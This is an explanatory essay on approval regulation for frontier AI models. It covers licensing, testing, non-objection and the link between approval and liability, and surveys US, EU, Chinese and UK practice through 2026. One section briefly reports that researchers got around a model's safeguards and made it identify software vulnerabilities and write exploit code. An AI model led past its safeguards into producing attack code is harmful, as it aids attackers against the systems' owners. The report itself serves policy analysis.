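# Should AI Regulators Formally Approve Frontier Models, and How Does Approval Affect Liability?

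## What does it mean for a regulator to approve an AI model?

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product until a government agency has examined test results and given permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates new types of aircraft. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies have proposed something similar for the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a system, lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley among those who have called for licensing. No US federal law requires licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews and, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.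 However, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the government's framework as "de facto" licensing, meaning that developers wait for the government's agreement even though no statute requires them to seek it.

Writers on the subject use "licence", "certification", "clearance" and "approval" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. But the official acts these words refer to differ in who must do something and in what the government is committed to afterwards.

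### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means one system can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. "Frontier model" has no agreed legal definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes after setting out several competing ones.

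*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous, and they concede that the wording is too imprecise for a statute. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, instead applies to foundation models that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer can easily check whether a model exceeds that number, but computing power is only a proxy for capability, and Anderljung and colleagues point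 out that better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. The June 2026 executive order relies on a classified benchmark of a model's ability to attack computer systems, so a model could meet one of these definitions but not the others.

Deployment means making a model available for use. In a full public release, anyone can use the model through a website or a programming interface, or can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a staged release, the developer first gives access only to selected customers or testers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Access can spread beyond the people the developer selected. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights, but Anderljung and colleagues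 report that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

Internal use is deployment inside the developer's own organisation, by its staff or its automated systems. A company may use a model to produce valuable inventions without ever selling access to it. Anderljung and colleagues argue that internal use and small trials blur the line between developing a model and deploying it. California's law mentions internal use separately from deployment. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the largest developers must describe how they assess risks and safeguards when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Summaries of risk assessments for internal models go to a state office in confidence and not to the public, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. A rule that requires approval "before deployment" therefore covers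 much more if deployment includes internal use.

### What officials can do before and after a release

The table lists the main official acts in rough order of strength. Its last row covers the power to intervene once a model is in use.

| Official act | Who must act | If the regulator is silent | What the regulator has vouched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the regulator about a planned model or release | Release goes ahead | Nothing |
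| Registration | The developer files details of itself or its model; the regulator records them | Depends on the rule: release waits for the entry, or filing is enough | At most, that the filing is complete |
| Testing without a verdict | The developer gives access; government staff run tests and report what they find | Release goes ahead | Its findings, but not that the model is safe enough |
| Non-objection | The developer submits information; the regulator must object if it wants to stop the release | Release goes ahead once the deadline passes | After a statement, that it saw no reason to object; after silence, nothing |
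| Certification by a private body | A private certifier assesses the developer or the model; the regulator authorises the certifier | Release goes ahead if the certifier has agreed | The certifier's competence, but not the model |
| Approval | The developer submits evidence; the regulator must say yes | Release remains unlawful | That this model met the legal standard, on this evidence and under these conditions |
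| Blocking or recall after release | The regulator must find grounds and issue an order | The model stays available | Nothing, unless it gave an approval earlier |

Governments can move along this scale over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need the regulator's permission to begin, so the regulator could stop a run by not acting. The proposal covers the training of models, not their release, but the obligations grow in the same way.

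Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to experiment on its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may market it. He distinguishes this from registration, in which many governments require a fee, a form or some test before a business can open or a product can go on sale. If a regulator can veto a product but doesn't require experiments, its veto is merely a barrier to entry. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does testing rather than approval because it evaluates models but has no power to license them. A developer may well delay a release after reading such an evaluation, but the developer still makes the decision.

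Under non-objection, a developer may release its model if the regulator does not object by a deadline. Similarly, the US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, as *Certified Safe* recounts, and a drug could go on sale if the time ran out. An outsider cannot tell whether officials who let a deadline pass studied the file closely or never opened it. Informal silence is even weaker evidence of approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that US authorities raised no objection when the AI company Anthropic announced the release of its model Fable, but that the government forced the model offline after launch.

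Certification is harder to rank because its force depends on whether the law requires it. A private certifier is a non-government body with official authority to assess developers or models; some US proposals call it an independent verification organisation. If certification is voluntary, a developer can release a model without it. If the law requires it for release, the certifier can block a model just as a regulator could, although no official has judged the model. Anderljung and colleagues think voluntary certification would help to build expertise but would probably be insufficient for frontier models. "Certification" can also mean government approval. The FAA uses the word for its own decisions, and the "model certification process" in *Certified Safe* is approval by a government regulator.

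Under that process, the regulator would first authorise the model's training. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" listing the conditions of lawful release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards. Such an approval would mean that the model had passed particular tests and could be released under particular conditions, but it would not guarantee that the model will do no harm. Approval also need not be a plain yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as covering whether, how and under what conditions a developer releases a system.

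A regulator can have the power to block or recall a model with or without an approval system. Carpenter observes that the FDA can remove an approved drug from the market, which makes approval reversible in practice, and Anderljung and colleagues note that authorities in other fields can bar people from activities that never needed permission. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, assesses both kinds of power. However, it places approval, licensing and filing requirements in a single indicator, which hides the difference between a system where a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it and one where the developer only has to file. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but that order doesn't affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

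### Approving a developer, a model or a use

A licence, in the strict sense, permits a person or firm to carry on an activity, whereas an approval is a decision about one product. A bank with a licence to operate does not ask its supervisor about each loan, but a drug company must obtain a new approval for each new drug. Aviation uses both. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the FAA's type certification, which approves an aircraft's design, and its production certification, which permits a manufacturer to build copies of that design. A manufacturer with production certification still needs approval for a new design.

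AI proposals mix company licensing with product approval. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft could need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI could need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also describes a single licence, granted before development starts, with conditions that last through training and deployment. If that licence covered all of a developer's models, the regulator would have approved the company's practices, and the company could release a new model that no official had examined. The "deployment licence" that Anderljung and colleagues discuss is closer to product approval, because the developer would need one for each new frontier model.

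Approving a model differs from approving a use. The FDA approves a drug for the uses stated on its label. A frontier model has no such short list of uses, and the same ability can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, Anderljung and colleagues note that a company may use a model's copywriting ability for internal communications, while a propagandist may use it for disinformation. Many AI rules therefore apply to the setting where a model is used, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, rather than to the model itself. Regulators can also combine the two approaches. A regulator might permit a model's general release while a health authority decides separately whether hospitals may use it for diagnosis. Or the regulator might let vetted security firms use a model but refuse a public release.

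It is also hard to define what counts as the same model. Other people can adapt a released model cheaply, and Carpenter asks which adaptations a regulator should treat as new products. Including them all could greatly increase the number of reviews, while including only a few could let risky versions escape scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues describe how further training, better prompts and access to outside tools can also extend what the original model does after release, so an approval given on the first day may poorly describe the system people are using a year later.

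### Liability, blame and the two kinds of error

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose an attacker uses a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The rules for such a case vary between legal systems, but a few terms recur.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The hospital might argue that a careful developer would have tested for this kind of attack. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, provided the claim's other conditions were met. A product defect is a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Whether a court would treat an AI model as a "product" at all is a separate question. Causation is the link between the defendant's conduct or product and the injury. The hospital would have to show that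 the model contributed to the break-in and that the connection was not too remote. Immunity protects a defendant from a claim that could otherwise succeed.

Blame is political or reputational, and it does not always fall on the party that is legally liable. If a regulator had approved the model, legislators might summon the agency's head to a hearing and newspapers might call for a resignation, while a court ordered only the developer to pay. Conversely, a company may owe damages for an accident that the public hardly notices. Officials can therefore have strong reasons to fear approving a model even when their agency will never owe damages.

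A regulator with the power to approve models can make two kinds of error. A false approval permits a model that proves harmful, and a false refusal blocks one that would have been safe enough. Delaying a safe enough model is also a false refusal, even if the regulator eventually approves it, because people go without its benefits in the meantime. Which error an overworked agency tends to make depends on what happens when it doesn't respond. If a model needs approval before release, neglecting the application keeps even a safe model off the market. Under a non-objection rule, the same neglect lets a dangerous model through, although the agency can accurately say it never approved it.

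Who may permit a release and who pays if it goes wrong are separate questions. Smith presents licensing as a way to act before harm and liability as a way to act after it, and Carpenter notes that many regulated industries have both. A legislature could require approval for every frontier model and leave the hospital's claim against the developer untouched, or it could require no approval and still grant developers immunity. Approval does not by itself tie the two together. That takes a separate rule from a legislature or a court, such as one that makes compliance a defence or one under which federal law displaces state injury claims.

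## Do governments approve frontier models today?

As of early December 2026, a developer could release a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without prior government permission. China comes closer to requiring approval, because a company there must complete an official registration before it opens a generative AI service to the public. Although US law does not require permission, the US government has intervened in some releases. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the company had just released, and OpenAI kept a new model from the general public because officials asked it to.

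### Testing agreements and an executive order

The main US tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It looks for abilities that could help someone attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so all five leading US developers were taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings and that developers also supply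 versions with weaker safeguards. Testers can use these versions to see what an attacker might get from a model after defeating its protections.

CAISI tests models but does not approve or reject them, and it cannot forbid a release. Developers take part voluntarily, and no statute makes CAISI permanent. The public may not learn the test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

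White House officials were already considering a stronger government role. Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed them in April because it could find security flaws in software unusually quickly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing the New York Times, reports that the options included a formal government review of every new model, while some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. The administration delayed the order for weeks because officials disagreed about how mandatory the programme should be.

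President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using the classified cyber benchmark and consulting other officials. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners for early access. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before partners get the model, so it doesn't limit how long the general public might have to wait.

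The claim that the United States has no licensing system comes from section 3(c), which states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the authority that agencies already hold under other laws, including export-control law, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

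### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general users, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards by trying to break them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US officials had therefore examined the safeguards and let the launch go ahead.

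Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those protections. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, after the government had learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

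The order did not make it illegal for American citizens to use Fable 5. But it affected the market well beyond its legal scope, because the company could not separate the users it was allowed to serve from those it was not.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets it inform a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect without a public rule and binds only the company that receives it.

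The department used both established powers in a new way. It had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that authority. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreign nationals of every country. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

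Members of Congress questioned the department's procedure as well as its power. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the statute. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the department's own letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When legislators asked who had made that evaluation, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and named CAISI.

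Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic. The company reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. A CAISI report would have been a useful check, but in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

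At the time, the government didn't publish the letter or its reasons for sending it, as Just Security noted in June. The letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review.

Officials lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access the next day.

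Accounts of how long this lasted differ slightly because they measure different periods. Based on the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the legal controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and general users were without Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 sooner, under the letter of 26 June.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller system that detects and blocks harmful requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is complete, the government's testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the government acted, which makes it hard to tell what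 standard Fable 5 failed to meet then but met at the end of June.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for later releases, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. The models came back partly because of changes to the product and partly, it seems, because of these commitments about future models.

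For those 18 days, the government ran something like an approval system for two named models, which certain users could not lawfully have until officials agreed. Anthropic called the 26 June decision the government's "approval", but the decision covered a limited question. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's 30 June announcement, in which he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product will reach people who should not have it. Passing such an evaluation does not establish that a model is safe enough for general use.

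### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for science policy and the other for cybersecurity, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners, but officials issued no order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

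The limited preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios called them "government-approved". OpenAI's wording could mean only that it told officials who the partners were, whereas Axios' wording implies that officials could have refused some of them. The public record doesn't settle which it was. Sam Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the request clearly changed what the company did. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes his post.

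CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a wide launch, but a White House official denied that any permission was needed or granted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Neither announcement included CAISI's results. OpenAI published some findings of its own. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. These findings show roughly what the company thought of the model's cyber abilities, but not what score or safeguard would have satisfied the government.

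Nobody has pointed to a legal power behind the request, and OpenAI was formally free to refuse rather than wait. However, Anthropic's models were still under export controls when OpenAI announced the preview, so OpenAI knew what the Commerce Department might do. In July, Kessler was asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

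The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. Axios' source said the company was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic switched off its models. OpenAI also had its own reason to cooperate, because it believed a short preview was the quickest way to a wide release. Under either explanation, the release of GPT-5.6 is a case of de facto approval.

### The August framework and later releases

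The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The companies at a White House meeting the next day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner found the same in mid-October.

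Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who attended briefings. Those people told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers models with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap, because an order like the one against Anthropic could not recall an open model after its release.

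The threshold for coverage is classified, according to The Next Web. Other details are also missing, though disclosing them would reveal little about how to attack a computer. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published criteria for choosing them. She also notes that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30-day period starts, what would justify extending it and what happens when it ends.

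The last of these points determines what kind of official act the review is. If a developer may release its model on day 31 whatever officials think, the framework provides only testing. If officials expect developers to wait for an answer, it works as approval. If officials must object before the deadline or lose the chance to, it resembles non-objection. The text of the executive order best fits testing alone, while the release of GPT-5.6 looks more like approval.

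The secrecy also makes later reviews difficult to follow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested it beforehand. If US officials also reviewed it, outsiders cannot learn from the framework how long they took or what they concluded, because the government has not committed to disclosing either. The public episodes of June and July may therefore be a poor guide to how often the US government now influences a release.

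On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and does not require government approval before a model is released. Congress had not required such approval by the start of December, when legislators were still reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal bills, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

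### US state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, but none of them requires developers to get a model approved. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to a state office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits.

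State officials can use these disclosure laws to punish a company that fails to report or misleads the public. A developer that accurately discloses a serious risk may still be able to release the model. However, the laws create documents that an injured person may later want to use against the developer.

### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act covers most frontier models under the name "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It does not have to wait for the Commission to reply before releasing the model.

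The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model for the evaluation. Article 93 allows it to require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

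These powers are more like what the US government did to Fable 5 than like drug licensing, because a model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The important difference is that the EU published its powers and their conditions in advance, so a developer can read Article 93 before training a model. Anthropic learned of its licence requirement from a letter that took effect when it arrived.

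China's main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The official term translates roughly as "filing" or "registration", but in practice officials examine the material and may test the service, and companies wait for the registration to go through before they launch it publicly.

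This kind of registration can work as permission, because the service stays closed until an official finishes the file. The provider must also submit the results of its own tests, which is part of what Carpenter requires of approval regulation. But officials mainly review content, including political content, and the process was not designed around the cyberattack abilities that worried US officials in 2026. It also does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. A Chinese registration is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined a model for catastrophic risks.

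The United Kingdom has no equivalent rule. UK AISI can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, and events in September showed how much its access depends on others' decisions. Kelly reports that the US government asked to test new models before UK AISI does, reportedly including every frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

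The table places each jurisdiction among the official acts described earlier.

| Jurisdiction | Closest official act | Legal basis | If officials give no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISI agreements and August framework | Testing without a verdict; de facto approval in the case of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409 | Release is lawful, though a developer may choose to wait |
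| United States: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Blocking after release, then approval of access for named organisations | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Foreign nationals' access remained unlawful without a licence |
| California, New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Notification and public disclosure; Illinois adds audits | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Release goes ahead |
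| European Union | Notification, with power to block or recall | AI Act | Release goes ahead |
| China | Registration that can work as approval, for services open to the public | Interim Measures of 2023 | The public service stays closed |
| United Kingdom | Testing without a verdict | Voluntary access | Release goes ahead |

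## Why do some want approval before release, and others not?

Supporters want to keep the most capable models off the market until officials approve them. Opponents expect approval to delay useful models, stop few dangerous ones and give officials a power they would misuse. Other critics think a decision just before release comes too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

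US senators discussed the idea on 16 May 2023, at a hearing with Sam Altman. Senator Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a new agency was necessary and said only that some tools might need a licence.

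Altman had not chosen between licensing models and registering them. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him suggesting a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", although registration need not involve any judgement of the model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he said the agency could decide which models needed a licence by their size or, as he preferred, by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Critics thought the plan was not ready, and Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* made that argument the same week.

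### The case for requiring a decision

Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case later in 2023. They argued that a frontier model may have dangerous abilities nobody has noticed, that its safeguards may fail after release, and that its abilities can spread quickly to criminals and hostile governments. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may therefore be too late to withdraw the model.

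Supporters also point to harms that money cannot put right. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a court can make the developer pay for repairs and lost income, but it cannot bring back a patient who died. If someone used a model to build a biological weapon, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) limits its proposals to four risks that the company considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

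Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replies in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) that AI models are more like software or speech than drugs. He notes that US law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication and does not make authors ask permission first. This comparison suits a model that drafts an essay better than one that writes and runs code to break into a network. The comparison also leaves the problem of compensation unsolved, since few publications could cause damage on the scale of a biological attack.

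Another argument for approval is that it would push developers to disclose more about their models. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and which safeguards failed, while the people the model might harm know only what the developer tells them. If the law requires approval before release, the developer has a strong reason to produce evidence and hand it over, because it cannot sell the model otherwise.

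Disclosure rules could provide much of the same evidence without giving officials a veto. But if the evidence is poor, a disclosure rule leaves the model on sale while officials pursue the developer for an inadequate report, whereas approval keeps the model off the market until the developer produces something better. Even when the evidence is good, officials may not know how to interpret it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a power to block models but accepts that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

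Competition gives supporters another reason to want a binding rule. Suppose two companies have similar models, and one gets a worrying test result and wants another month to investigate. If it waits, its rival may take its customers. A rule that makes both companies finish the same tests removes much of that risk. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, adds that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time.

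The same rivalry also has benefits. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "constant leapfrogging" between developers had helped drive progress. A US rule would also not bind every competitor. Sexton's proposal would cover any company that releases a frontier model in the United States, but Castro points out that Americans could still download models that foreign developers released openly.

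The security case for holding back a US model depends on how far it is ahead of Chinese models, so it can justify delaying one release but not the next. In June 2026, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back a US model denies attackers little. But a delay could help when a US model is several months ahead, by giving defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get anything similar.

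### What supporters propose now

Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 justified licensing. They would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not adequately control. They also warned that hasty regulation could lock in poor standards, and that an agency without enough experts could be swayed by the companies it regulates.

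Amodei also worried about acting too early. He writes that legislation in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks, so Anthropic backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He later concluded from Anthropic's model Mythos Preview that disclosure was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary accompanying his essay, reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei now wants FAA-style regulation, with power to block or reverse a model's release.

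Anthropic's detailed framework is less strict than the FAA comparison suggests. It would require a developer to test its models, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator, but unlike an aircraft manufacturer, the developer would not need government approval before releasing a model. A government agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access. In any of these cases, the agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

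This is a power to block, which differs from approval as defined here. One optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it might have no grounds to intervene if government scientists found a danger that both the developer and the outside evaluator had missed.

Sexton's proposal is closer to approval. He wants an independent evaluation to determine whether each new frontier model is safe to release, and he wants models that fail it kept off the market. The evaluator could be CAISI or a private body that the government licenses. A compulsory review that can stop a release is a veto, whoever carries it out, though Sexton says he does not aim to give the government a "standing veto". He objects mainly to the White House using such a power without rules. He thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is far too small for the work and asks for at least $100 million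 a year.

### Delay, incumbents and political power

Castro's main practical objection is delay. Developers often produce new models within months, whereas he says the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Sexton concedes that government agencies can be slow. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026) that CAISI's tests have not noticeably slowed releases, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days. But CAISI did not have to certify that those models were safe. An agency that must formally approve models may want more evidence and take longer to examine it.

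Delay is especially harmful when people can use the same model to attack a system or to repair it. A hospital's security staff could use a model like Mythos to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Mowshowitz reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos through its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, but the White House refused. He quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thought the refusal did little harm in that case but set a worrying precedent.

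Staged release is the usual answer. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to a model. This should work well for a large bank or power company that officials already know, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software might still have to wait. Castro would rather put the effort into repairing insecure systems, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI. Those repairs are worth making under any policy, but they take time, which supporters hope a delayed release would provide.

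Approval could also help companies that already lead the market, because they can more easily afford lawyers and testing staff. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Several of Anderljung's co-authors on the 2023 paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. These interests are a good reason to examine the proposals closely, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong.

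A high threshold for regulation can protect small companies. Anthropic would regulate a developer only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt most start-ups. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations that are regulated. Neither measure deals with the risk of favouritism, where a company with good contacts in Washington gets a new model before its competitors.

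Favouritism is part of a broader objection about political power. Castro argues that once a company needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the government would have had far more leverage if it could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar argument and thinks the danger of retaliation is particularly high because people use AI for political and artistic expression.

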